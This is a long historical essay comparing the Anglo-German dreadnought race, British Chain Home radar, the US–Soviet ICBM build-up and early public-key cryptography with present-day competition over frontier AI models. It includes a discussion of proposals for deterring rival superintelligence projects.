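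Britain cut its orders for large warships between 1905–06 and 1908–09 to save money. The budget for 1905–06 provided for Dreadnought and four battlecruisers, one of which the government later dropped. In 1906–07 the Admiralty planned four dreadnoughts but ordered three, because relations with France had improved and Japan had destroyed much of Russia's fleet. Even that small cut caused an outcry in Parliament. In 1908–09 Britain ordered only two, while Germany's budget that year paid for four.

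The reaction came in the winter of 1908–09, when the Admiralty learned that Germany had ordered two of the following year's ships several months early. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now feared 17, possibly 21, against Britain's 18. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs the evidence behind these figures. The naval attaché in Berlin had visited shipyards, and visitors from Argentina had seen about a hundred large guns nearing completion at the Krupp works in Essen. Later in 1909 the Admiralty heard that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and guns, for half a year's work. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

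Reginald McKenna was known as an opponent of high military spending when he became the minister in charge of the navy. By early 1909 he was demanding a large programme and was ready to resign over it. According to a press report of the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, McKenna told Parliament that other powers fixed the limits of the British navy. The Spectator (1909) found the government's forecasts of German strength so confused that it declined to discuss them. A correspondent in The Spectator's *The Naval Situation* (1909) found the alarm almost incredible, because everyone had recently agreed that the navy met the two-power standard and would do so for years.

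The public slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait." David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill resisted because the ships would compete with social reform for money. The cabinet agreed to start four dreadnoughts and to add another four if they proved necessary. It eventually ordered all eight, up from two the year before.

Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. In March 1909 Tirpitz had admitted that ships had been ordered early, but explained that this secured a better price and that the yards would still deliver on the normal dates. Seligmann concludes that the Admiralty drew the wrong inference from accurate information. British officers had seen how modern the German yards and gun factories were, but knew much less about late design changes, failed inspections and the slow delivery of armour by a manufacturer with almost no competition. German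 yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship.

Some of the information came from people at British arms companies that stood to gain from a larger naval programme. When H. H. Mulliner, who managed one of these companies, warned of Krupp's expansion in 1906, a senior naval officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Seligmann takes this request as a sign of careful assessment. Yet one of the two most important sources in 1909 was Trevor Dawson of Vickers, another of these companies. Dawson's reports agreed with the attaché's, so they may well have been honest, but the Admiralty was less consistently wary of commercial motives than its treatment of Mulliner suggests.

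When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17. Counting ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26, according to Bönker. Either way, Germany had less than 60% of Britain's total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted. Dreadnought had entered service less than eight years earlier. Designs kept improving, and within about five years new battleships outclassed it, so each side had to keep up in quality as well as numbers.

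The outcome depended largely on money. The British government raised new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, its parliament resisted higher taxes, and it also had to fund one of the largest armies in Europe. Bönker judges that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, and that German naval leaders refused to accept this until 1914. Attempts to agree limits failed, including the British war minister's visit to Berlin in 1912. By then, both countries had large shipbuilding industries, as well as newspapers and political parties that treated a strong fleet as a mark of national greatness.

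### The cheaper alternative

Submarines and torpedo boats could also defend Britain, and they cost far less than battleships. A single torpedo could sink a battleship, so even a small navy could now threaten a large one. Fisher wrote in January 1904 that within a few years no fleet would be able to remain in the Mediterranean or the English Channel. Under what historians call "flotilla defence", large numbers of small craft would guard home waters against invasion, and fast battlecruisers would protect trade and the empire.

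Lord Selborne, then the minister in charge of the navy, was unconvinced, noting that the Japanese, who were winning their war with Russia, did not seem to think the battleship was dead. Parliament and the public also measured naval strength in battleships. Ross argues that Fisher accepted Dreadnought as a temporary step, to prove the turbines and big guns and prepare the way for battlecruisers. Dreadnought was built at Portsmouth, a naval dockyard that Fisher knew well and could hurry. Private companies built the battlecruisers, and the first was not ready for trials until autumn 1908. By then Dreadnought had been in service for nearly two years, and a committee that Fisher had set up had recommended more ships like it. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, blames the navy as an institution for failing to respond effectively to new technology.

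The war gave some support to both sides of this argument. The British battle fleet kept German battleships in harbour for much of the war, but German submarines endangered Britain's imports throughout. Dreadnought missed Jutland, the one great battle between the two fleets, and its only notable success was ramming and sinking a submarine.

### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about how much of this Fisher intended and which rival he had in mind. Arthur Marder, writing in the 1960s, saw Dreadnought and the other reforms as preparation for war with Germany. In 1989, Jon Sumida explained them mainly by the navy's shortage of money. A decade later, Nicholas Lambert also emphasised the role of submarines and argued that Fisher was planning flotilla defence. Sumida and Lambert both thought Fisher was more concerned with France and Russia than with Germany.

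In *Evolution or Revolution?*, Seligmann and Morgan-Owen reject both accounts. They describe gradual change in a navy that continued to rely on its battle fleet, and object to writing history around plans that Fisher never carried out. They also complain that Sumida and Lambert rely on guesses about what missing files contained. They are parties to the dispute, but the objection has some force, because Fisher adapted his arguments to suit the listener. In a 1904 paper, he declared the battleship useless but listed a fast battleship among the four types of ship the navy needed.

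The dispute affects how strongly this case supports the idea that rivalry drives states towards the frontier. Marder attributes the leap in quality to rivalry with Germany. Sumida and Lambert argue that Britain was trying to stay ahead of several rivals on a limited budget, and that the better ship was partly a way to save money. Bönker's account fits Sumida and Lambert's view better for 1905, since German shipbuilding became a leading consideration in British decisions only after the German laws of 1906 and 1908. The evidence that Britain was responding to Germany is much clearer for the eight ships of 1909, because McKenna and the admirals gave Germany as their reason in private letters as well as in public. Lambert suspects that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money, but McKenna had built his career on cutting military budgets and had little to gain by pretending.

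Rivalry with Germany therefore explains the race to build more battleships better than it explains the invention of the dreadnought, which began that race. Going first gave Britain a lead of about three years, and for most of that time it ordered fewer ships. It stayed ahead afterwards because it had more shipyards and could raise more in taxes.

Those advantages mattered so much because a battleship was very hard to copy. Fisher kept the details of Dreadnought unusually secret, but White pointed out that nobody could hide so large a ship from professionals, so foreign navies had the design information they needed. But Germany still needed building berths long enough for the larger hull, and heavy guns and turrets that took longer to make than the hull itself. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its Essen works between 1903 and 1908. By contrast, a rival that obtains the weights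 of an AI model can make another copy for almost nothing. It still needs chips to run the model at scale, but it does not have to wait three years for the first copy to work.

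## Radar: Britain and Germany, 1935–1940

Radar locates aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes. Britain and Germany both had working sets before the Second World War, and some of the German ones were better engineered. But Britain had many more stations operating when the war began, because its government had started building a chain of them to a fairly crude design while research continued.

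### From a death ray to a chain of stations

Throughout the interwar years, British governments worried about being bombed, first by a large French bomber force and then by the new German air force, the Luftwaffe, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System*. In exercises in the summer of 1934, most of the bombers sent against London never met a fighter. Even when the defenders knew where and when the attacks would come, 70% of the bombers got through. Early in 1935 a committee redrew the home defence plan to face Germany, but the new plan still included no way to detect bombers early enough.

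In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew, as rumours of a German "death ray" suggested. Watson-Watt and an assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that radio waves could not do this, but that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. On 26 February they set up a receiver a few miles from a BBC transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew back and forth. They picked up echoes on three of its four runs, at distances of up to eight miles.

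The government approved a coastal chain that September and in December provided £60,000 for the first five stations (Lynch 2019, *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*). The system eventually cost about £10 million, so the first commitment was less than 1% of the total.

Construction went slowly, and by the summer of 1937 only one of the five stations worked satisfactorily. The Air Ministry estimated that if it waited for the other four before starting the rest, the chain could not be ready before the spring of 1940. With the Treasury's agreement, it went ahead with all twenty at once. The Luftwaffe began its main attack on Britain in July 1940, so waiting would have left very little margin.

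In his 1959 memoir *The Pulse of Radar*, Watson-Watt put the approach into a rule: "Give them the third best to go on with", because the second best "comes too late" and the best "never comes" (quoted in Glueckstein, 2022). He says in the same passage that this "Cult of the Imperfect" was unconscious when the team designed the system, so the rule describes the approach in hindsight, though it fits the decisions of 1935 and 1937 well.

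### How the sets compared

Watson-Watt's team began with ordinary short-wave radio equipment because it already existed. Its waves were very long by later standards, and long waves need large aerials. A typical station in the chain, which became known as Chain Home, had four steel towers 110 metres high for transmitting and several wooden ones for receiving, according to *Radar Personalities*, a history of Watson-Watt's work.

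The transmitter sent a pulse lasting 20 millionths of a second, up to 25 times a second, over a wide arc of sky. An echo from an aircraft 80 miles away came back in a little under a thousandth of a second, and the delay gave the distance. Operators found the aircraft's direction by comparing the echo's strength in two aerials set at right angles, and its height by comparing the echo's strength in aerials at different levels on the tower.

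The German Freya also gave early warning, but it used much shorter waves, so its aerial was small enough to turn and search in every direction. The Würzburg used even shorter waves and tracked aircraft more precisely.

| | Chain Home | Freya | Würzburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Early warning | Early warning | Precise tracking |
| Frequency | 20–30 MHz | About 125 MHz | About 560 MHz |
| Wavelength | 10–15 metres | 2.4 metres | 0.5 metres |
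| Range | About 80 miles on average | 37 miles at first, later 75 | Up to 43 miles (later, larger model) |
| Working in September 1939 | About 20 stations | At least 8 sets | None |

*Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* counts the German designs of 1939 among the best in the world. Air of Authority, a history of the Royal Air Force's organisation, judges British radar inferior in many ways but better organised. But Britain's Chain Home had about twice the range of Germany's early Freya.

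Counts of the British stations vary slightly. Lynch gives 20 for September 1939, while *Radar Personalities* gives about 25, including six on the south coast. *RAF Radar Home* lists 21 main stations for the Battle of Britain in 1940. By then Britain had also added Chain Home Low, a smaller set with a range of about 30 miles that could detect aircraft flying below 1,000 feet, which the main stations missed. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, no Chain Home Low sets were ready when war broke out, but by the battle they covered nearly all of the south and east coasts.

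Before the war, the manufacturer had delivered eight Freya radars to the German forces, which had deployed them along the border, according to the Science Museum Group's *Piece of "Freya" German radar equipment*. The first Würzburgs entered service in May 1940. Germany eventually built over 1,000 Freyas and 4,000 Würzburgs, most of them later in the war, when its own cities were being bombed.

### From an echo to a fighter

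A radar echo was of little use by itself. It might come from a British aircraft, neighbouring stations might report the same raid in different places, and a bomber flew about four miles a minute, so a report was soon out of date. Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command from 1936, built an organisation to turn echoes into orders. His official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), describes how it worked.

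Each station telephoned its readings to a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff combined overlapping reports into a single track for each raid. They also decided whether the aircraft were hostile, which Dowding considered their hardest and most important task. Officers from the bomber and coastal forces, who knew where British aircraft were supposed to be, sat with them. During 1940 British aircraft also began to carry a device that changed their radar echo in a recognisable way.

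The filter room then passed the track by direct telephone line to several operations rooms at once, where staff marked it with counters on a large map. The counters came in three colours, one for each five-minute period, and staff removed them after fifteen minutes so that nobody acted on an old position. The radar stations could not follow a raid once it crossed the coast, so the Observer Corps tracked it by eye and ear and reported through its own centres.

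Dowding thought it impossible to direct the fighting from headquarters. Headquarters identified raids and, where there was doubt, assigned them to one of the large regional commands, called groups. The group commander decided which sectors should respond and with how many fighters. The sector commander chose the units and guided them to the enemy.

The sector also had to know where its own fighters were. Selected aircraft transmitted a radio signal for 15 seconds in every minute, and two or three ground stations took bearings on it to fix the aircraft's position. The controller could then give the pilots a course and height in a simple spoken code. The pilots still had to spot the enemy by eye before they could attack.

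Much of this was older than radar. Britain had organised the air defence of London after German raids in 1917 and founded the Observer Corps in 1925. The Air Ministry and Fighter Command worked out how to control fighters from radar reports before most of the stations were built. By 1940 they had been improving the system for about four years.

Pearl Harbor shows how much the organisation mattered. In December 1941 a US military radar there plotted the approaching Japanese aircraft, but *Radar Personalities* notes that no warning followed, because there was no effective system for assessing and reporting the plots.

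### What difference it made in 1940

At its average range, Chain Home detected a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour about nineteen minutes before it could reach the station. Fighters at "readiness" could take off within five minutes, which left some time to climb. Without that warning, Britain would have needed fighters permanently in the air over every likely target. *Radar Personalities* estimates that radar at least tripled the effective strength of the fighter force by making such patrols unnecessary. But Britain could never have sustained those patrols, so the estimate probably overstates radar's advantage over whatever Britain would have done instead.

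Dowding called the warnings "a vital factor" and thought that nothing else could have provided them. He was judging a system he had built, but he was frank about its faults. Its estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400%, and the defences of the south and west were far from complete when the battle began. The German fighter commander Adolf Galland, whom Glueckstein quotes, also thought that radar and fighter control had given Britain an extraordinary advantage, though a defeated commander may have reasons to credit the enemy's equipment.

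Others give radar less credit. Churchill wrote that the battle "was fought by eye and ear", since the Observer Corps did most of the tracking over land. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* rejects the idea that radar was pivotal. Lynch thinks Britain would probably have lost more fighters on the ground without Chain Home, but accepts that the Luftwaffe might have failed anyway. Some historians doubt that the air battle alone prevented an invasion. RUSI's *The Battle of Britain Debate* traces this argument to 1958, when Duncan Grinnell-Milne mainly credited the Royal Navy.

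German mistakes also helped Britain. Bombing damaged three of the southern radar stations rather severely. The worst damage took about a month to repair, though the station was partly working again after about two weeks. On 15 August 1940 Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, questioned whether to continue the attacks, because none of the stations seemed to be out of action (the RAF Museum's *RADAR* quotes the order). A longer campaign might have opened a serious gap in radar coverage.

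The night raids are perhaps the best evidence that radar alone was not enough. The same chain warned of bombers after dark, but its readings were not accurate enough to bring a pilot within sight of one unless searchlights had lit it up. *Making vision into power* (2008), a thesis on how Britain acquired the system, contrasts the success by day with the failure by night. It attributes the failure more to a lack of accurate ground radar to guide the fighters, poor selection and training of crews, and too few maintenance staff and test instruments than to the radar sets carried by night fighters, which earlier accounts blamed. An effective system arrived too late to stop the Blitz, the German night bombing of British cities.

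That delay was partly a result of building Chain Home first. Britain had few radar specialists, and the small group who set priorities in the 1930s put long-range warning ahead of equipment for night fighting. They expected massed attacks at the start of a war, and their choice looks right given the events of summer 1940.

*Making vision into power* also warns against "dysfunctional diffusion", or spreading a new technology too fast. It finds that important radars on the south coast performed below their best for trivial reasons.

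### Why Britain built the chain first

Rivalry with Germany was a major reason Britain built Chain Home. The government paid for it to meet a danger that ministers and officers had identified at the time, and no company would have built it for profit. According to *Radar Personalities*, no target in Britain in 1940 was more than about twenty minutes' flight from the coast, so everyone involved could see the value of a few minutes' warning.

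Germany had less reason to hurry because it expected to be the attacker. Its fighters were mainly for supporting the army, while anti-aircraft guns were to protect German territory. Its services also had trouble sharing what they learned. NavWeaps' *Initial Development* describes secrecy and jealousy between them, with progress depending heavily on personal contacts. Britain was better able to adopt radar because Fighter Command already had the plotting rooms, telephone lines and trained observers to use radar reports.

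Rivalry also pushed Britain towards offence. The expansion plan of 1935 provided for 70 bomber squadrons at home and 35 fighter squadrons, because the Air Staff believed the country's main protection would be its ability to bomb the enemy. Lynch notes that Fighter Command usually got a poor share of the air force's budget, and credits Chain Home's progress to the advocacy of Dowding, Watson-Watt and Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence. If less determined people had held those posts, Britain might have responded to the same threat by building more bombers and completing the radar chain later.

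Chain Home was also easier to deploy widely than an AI model that finds software flaws. Coastal radar stations could not attack anyone, so building more of them posed little threat to Germany and gave criminals nothing to steal. The stations, filter rooms and fighter squadrons all served one air force, whose commanders could order people to use the new equipment.

### The Tizard Mission

While building Chain Home, Britain was also looking for much better radar that was small enough to fit in an aircraft. This needed microwaves, which are very short radio waves, but existing equipment could not generate them with enough power. In early 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a device that could, called the cavity magnetron. It used a magnetic field to steer electrons past a ring of hollows in a metal block. The hollows resonated and produced microwaves,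 much as a whistle produces a note when someone blows across its opening.

British industry was too busy with urgent war production to exploit the magnetron fully. In September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, a mission organised by Tizard took it and other military secrets to the United States, then neutral. Britain wanted American help to develop the devices and American factories to mass-produce them. The Radiation Laboratory was set up for this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. It grew from thirty staff to nearly 4,000 and developed compact microwave radars for navigation and combat.

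Britain had therefore continued to pursue the best radar while accepting the third best for the coast. When it had the magnetron, which was more advanced than anything in Chain Home, it gave up sole possession to get the device into use sooner. The threat from Germany made this easier to accept, because a device that Britain could not manufacture in quantity would do little to win the war. But Britain shared the magnetron only with a friendly government, in secret, so the mission is a precedent for giving allies access to a frontier technology, not for releasing one to the public.

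## Intercontinental missiles: the Soviet Union and the United States, 1957–1967

On 21 August 1957 a Soviet R-7 rocket flew 6,000 kilometres from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast. It was the first successful long flight by an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The dummy warhead broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, but the Soviet government announced a success five days later. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

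By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles ready to launch. The Soviet Union never had more than about six launch pads for the R-7.

### A good rocket and a poor weapon

The R-7 had to lift a warhead of more than five tonnes, so Sergei Korolev designed a missile that weighed 280 tonnes with its fuel. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away unless it stays extremely cold, so crews could not fuel the missile in advance. They needed almost twenty hours to prepare it and could keep it ready for no more than a day. The launch sites were expensive. They were also so large that American spy planes could easily photograph them, which meant an enemy might well destroy the missiles before launch.

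These faults hardly mattered for Sputnik, because a satellite launch can be delayed by a day. Later versions of the R-7 became some of the most reliable space launchers ever built.

The Soviet armed forces had planned about fifty launch pads. RussianSpaceWeb lists only two at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan, and four at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and some other counts are lower. The first pad at Plesetsk went on alert in December 1959. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews there put an improved R-7 with a nuclear warhead on its pad.

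| | R-7 | Minuteman |
|---|---|---|
| First on alert | December 1959 | Late 1962 |
| Propellant | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | Solid |
| Time needed to launch | Almost 20 hours | Minutes |
| Time it could stay ready | About a day | Indefinitely |
| Sites | Large pads above ground at two bases | Underground silos across six areas |
| Largest force | About six pads | 1,000 missiles |

In May 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, asked Korolev about storable propellants, which keep at ordinary temperatures and would let crews leave a missile fuelled. Korolev insisted that they would not work for an ICBM and proposed another missile using liquid oxygen. Khrushchev told his son that Korolev seemed keener on space records than on defence. That August the government approved the R-16, designed by Korolev's rival Mikhail Yangel. It used storable propellants and weighed half as much as the R-7.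 By 1965 the Soviet Union had more than 200 R-16s.

Watson-Watt's rule about radar, to build what is available while waiting for something better, suited Chain Home better than the R-7. Chain Home was good enough to do its job, but fifty R-7 launch pads would have been easy targets. The Soviet Union could also wait for a better missile because it had already deployed many simpler ones with shorter ranges. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1961 that it had 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within reach of NATO targets in Europe. At the time it had almost no missiles that could reach the United States.

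### The missile gap

Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Many Americans already believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. This fear became known as the "missile gap" and was a prominent issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy narrowly won.

American analysts had very little evidence to check the boast against. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), that Soviet secrecy kept Western spies out of the missile programme for most of the 1950s. U-2 spy planes photographed the test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have based missiles. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet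 protests.

Where evidence was missing, the US armed services made estimates that suited them. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted about 50. The CIA's figure was in between. Bird and Bird accept that the services may have believed their own figures, but point out that there was little evidence for any of them beyond a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity.

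In April 1960 a small team from the services and intelligence agencies concluded that Tyuratam was the only working ICBM site. The team had missed Plesetsk, but its conclusion was far closer to the truth than the official estimate, which projected 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961.

Finding no missiles in one place did not rule them out elsewhere, so analysts needed pictures of every likely site. Corona, a secret American satellite programme, provided them. Its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

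In September 1961 the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in a new *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), since published by the State Department. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, maintaining that there had been about 50 in mid-1961. The true number was probably below 10. The agencies correctly judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation missiles and move on to the next generation.

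The mistake resembles the British naval scare of 1909 but was much larger. At worst, the Admiralty feared about twice as many dreadnoughts as Germany built. The Air Force forecast 200 missiles, at least eight times the figure the agencies settled on in September 1961.

### How the United States came to build a thousand

The United States was already developing two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, when the R-7 flew. Sputnik made the work more urgent. Bird and Bird report that Sputnik led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes and to give new support to science and students.

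Atlas had some of the R-7's faults. In February 1958, the US Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* described Atlas and Titan as expensive and complex. The Air Force expected to begin replacing them in 1963 with Minuteman, a simpler and cheaper missile. Supporters of Atlas wanted to build many more in the meantime. According to TIME's *Defense Atlas at the Gap*, they argued that Atlas had succeeded in nine of its last eleven tests and could carry a bigger bomb than Minuteman, but they had not yet persuaded the Air Force's senior commanders.

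When the United States reached 200 ICBMs, around the end of 1962, 126 were Atlas, 54 were Titan and only 20 were Minuteman, according to TIME's *Defense 200 on Target*. The US force was already at least twice the estimated size of the Soviet force.

Minuteman suited mass deployment. Its solid fuel was stored inside the missile, so the Air Force could leave it in an underground silo for long periods, and one control centre could run ten missiles. It was also cheap by the standards of nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, priced 100 of them in silos at $461 million, or about $4.6 million each (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). Six submarines carrying 96 Polaris missiles would cost $1,072 million, or about $11 million per missile, though submarines were much harder to find.

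Building quickly made later design changes harder. The engineers had designed Minuteman for a single massive attack, so a crew had to fire all ten of its missiles or none. Kennedy and McNamara wanted to be able to fire a few and hold the rest back. The National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal* explains that the Air Force had to redesign the control centres for this. The Air Force also decided to move the centres' generators underground so that they could keep working for weeks after an attack. But construction at the second base was too far advanced for this change, so the Air Force introduced it at the third.

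The services also disagreed about how many missiles to buy. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 Minutemen in silos and no Polaris missiles. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and 100 Minutemen. By 1967 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and another 300 on mobile launchers. McNamara proposed 900 in silos and 100 on mobile launchers. Together, the services' plans for missiles and bombers would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than McNamara's.

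McNamara argued that the extra weapons would achieve very little. His staff estimated that in 1967, on middling assumptions, either force could answer a Soviet attack by destroying 79% of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. The argument is weaker for military targets. If nearly everything went wrong, the smaller force would destroy 43% of the unprotected ICBM sites and the larger one 97%. McNamara's argument therefore also rested on a judgement about what the missiles were for. He rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it was almost certainly impossible, would cost too much and might provoke an arms race.

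By then McNamara knew that the missile gap did not exist. In his memorandum he estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, but he still recommended 1,000 Minutemen. New missiles in silos took about 26 months to deliver, so he planned for the force the Soviet Union might have later. He thought it could include 400 to 1,100 protected ICBM sites by 1967. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), he said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". The false alarm of 1957 to 1961 therefore explains the early rush better than it explains the final number of missiles, which resulted more from uncertainty about the future and a compromise with the Air Force.

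By the end of 1967 all 1,000 Minutemen were on alert, and the Soviet Union was catching up. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that it would have 600 to 700 launchers by the 1968 financial year. The Soviet build-up may partly have been a response to Minuteman, but the agencies had already concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as they could get them.

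Rivalry explains both the R-7 and Minuteman well, since no company would have paid for either, but it did not consistently favour the frontier over wide deployment. The Soviet Union demonstrated the new weapon first, gained prestige from it and then waited. The demonstration frightened the United States, which built missiles in quantity. A government that shows off a frontier AI model might likewise alarm its rival long before the model is of much practical use to its own side.

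The missile race is a weaker guide to the benefits of wide use, because a single air force controlled the thousand Minuteman missiles and used them to threaten another country. They were much more like a thousand copies of a model controlled by one military command than like a thousand hospitals installing patches.

### The nuclear comparison in arguments about AI

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons focus more on deterrence than on how many missiles each side built. The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

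Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, endangers its rivals. The state may dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the AI. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could. They could spy on the developer, secretly corrupt the training of its model, attack the power or cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

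Mutual assured destruction discourages a state from using its weapons, but leaves it free to build them, and even encourages it to build enough of them that some would survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to discourage states from even finishing the most dangerous models, so the history of Minuteman offers little evidence that their scheme would work. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better precedent. Under it, the two superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres.

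The proposal would restrain frontier development while leaving most deployment alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that merely run services for consumers, and they expect a country's strength to depend heavily on how well it adopts AI. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so a rival would have to know how a data centre was using them. Corona could settle the missile gap because missile sites are recognisable in satellite photographs, whereas a satellite that finds a data centre cannot show what is running inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to the rules. Without some such check, a state could make an error as large as the Air Force's and attack a harmless project.

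An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that deterrence would fail altogether. If the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, each side will fear losing the race more than an accident, and will rush to launch an unsafe system first. On this view, nuclear deterrence held because the weapons made war irrational, and AGI creates no similar restraint.

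This objection assumes that a lead can be decisive and that rivals cannot sabotage a project in time. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, rushing achieves nothing. The R-7 gives some reason to doubt that being first is enough, since four years after flying an ICBM the Soviet Union still could not threaten America with many of them. But software can go from a test to widespread use far faster than a missile can, so the example is not conclusive.

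Hendrycks and colleagues' second nuclear comparison, with the controls that keep uranium away from terrorists, is much more relevant to deployment. They would let technologies spread freely if they mainly help defenders, and restrict those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. The restricted group would include AI that can attack power grids and water systems, because the operators of these systems may take years to install patches. They would track advanced chips much as governments track uranium, and guard the weights of the most capable models. Uranium is a reasonable comparison for chips, which are also scarce and hard to make, but a poor one for weights, which are very easy to copy.

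In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares the American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He expected the United States to have models like Mythos at least six months before China did, and feared that China might act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's trade routes and chip factories. The Soviet Union put off serious talks on limiting weapons until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

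The comparison already fits less well. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but China's Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack about three months after Mythos first did, though less reliably. A lead that short gives a rival less reason to risk a war, but it also leaves less time to negotiate before the lead disappears.

Ferguson also wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and an agreement between the United States and China to keep models like Mythos from spreading. In support, Ferguson notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and that nuclear power supplies about 4% of the world's energy. The figures show that a technology with military and civilian uses can spread mainly as a weapon. But comparing the number of warheads with the number of reactors exaggerates the contrast,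 because one reactor can supply a city while most warheads sit in storage.

The example also counts against Ferguson's proposal. Ferguson blames the decline of nuclear power partly on political overreaction to a few accidents, and considers this decline a real loss. A ban on releasing advanced models to the public could cause a similar loss by leaving hospitals and water companies without the strongest models, which only governments and a few companies would have.

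## Secret codes and stockpiled software flaws, 1970–2021

Secret codes and software flaws are closer precedents for AI cyber capability than ships, radar stations or missiles. An intelligence agency that keeps a better code or a software flaw to itself may make its own citizens easier to attack, because they use much the same software as the people it spies on. A navy that keeps its best battleship to itself does not create this risk.

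### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. Armies used couriers for this, at great expense, but strangers had no practical way to do it. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, realised that sharing a key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one for decrypting them. Ellis called this "non-secret encryption", and it is now usually called public-key cryptography.

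Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which take impossibly long to find if they are large enough. The primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long. In a small example of the modern method, the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver uses the primes to work out that raising 31 to the power 7 recovers the message. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original number.

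GCHQ kept the work secret and seems to have made little use of it. Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the public-key idea in 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977, four years after Cocks, three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as his, now called RSA after their initials.

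GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it released the first of six papers dating from 1970 to 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the discovery in parallel. Two of Ellis's papers from 1970 came out only in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

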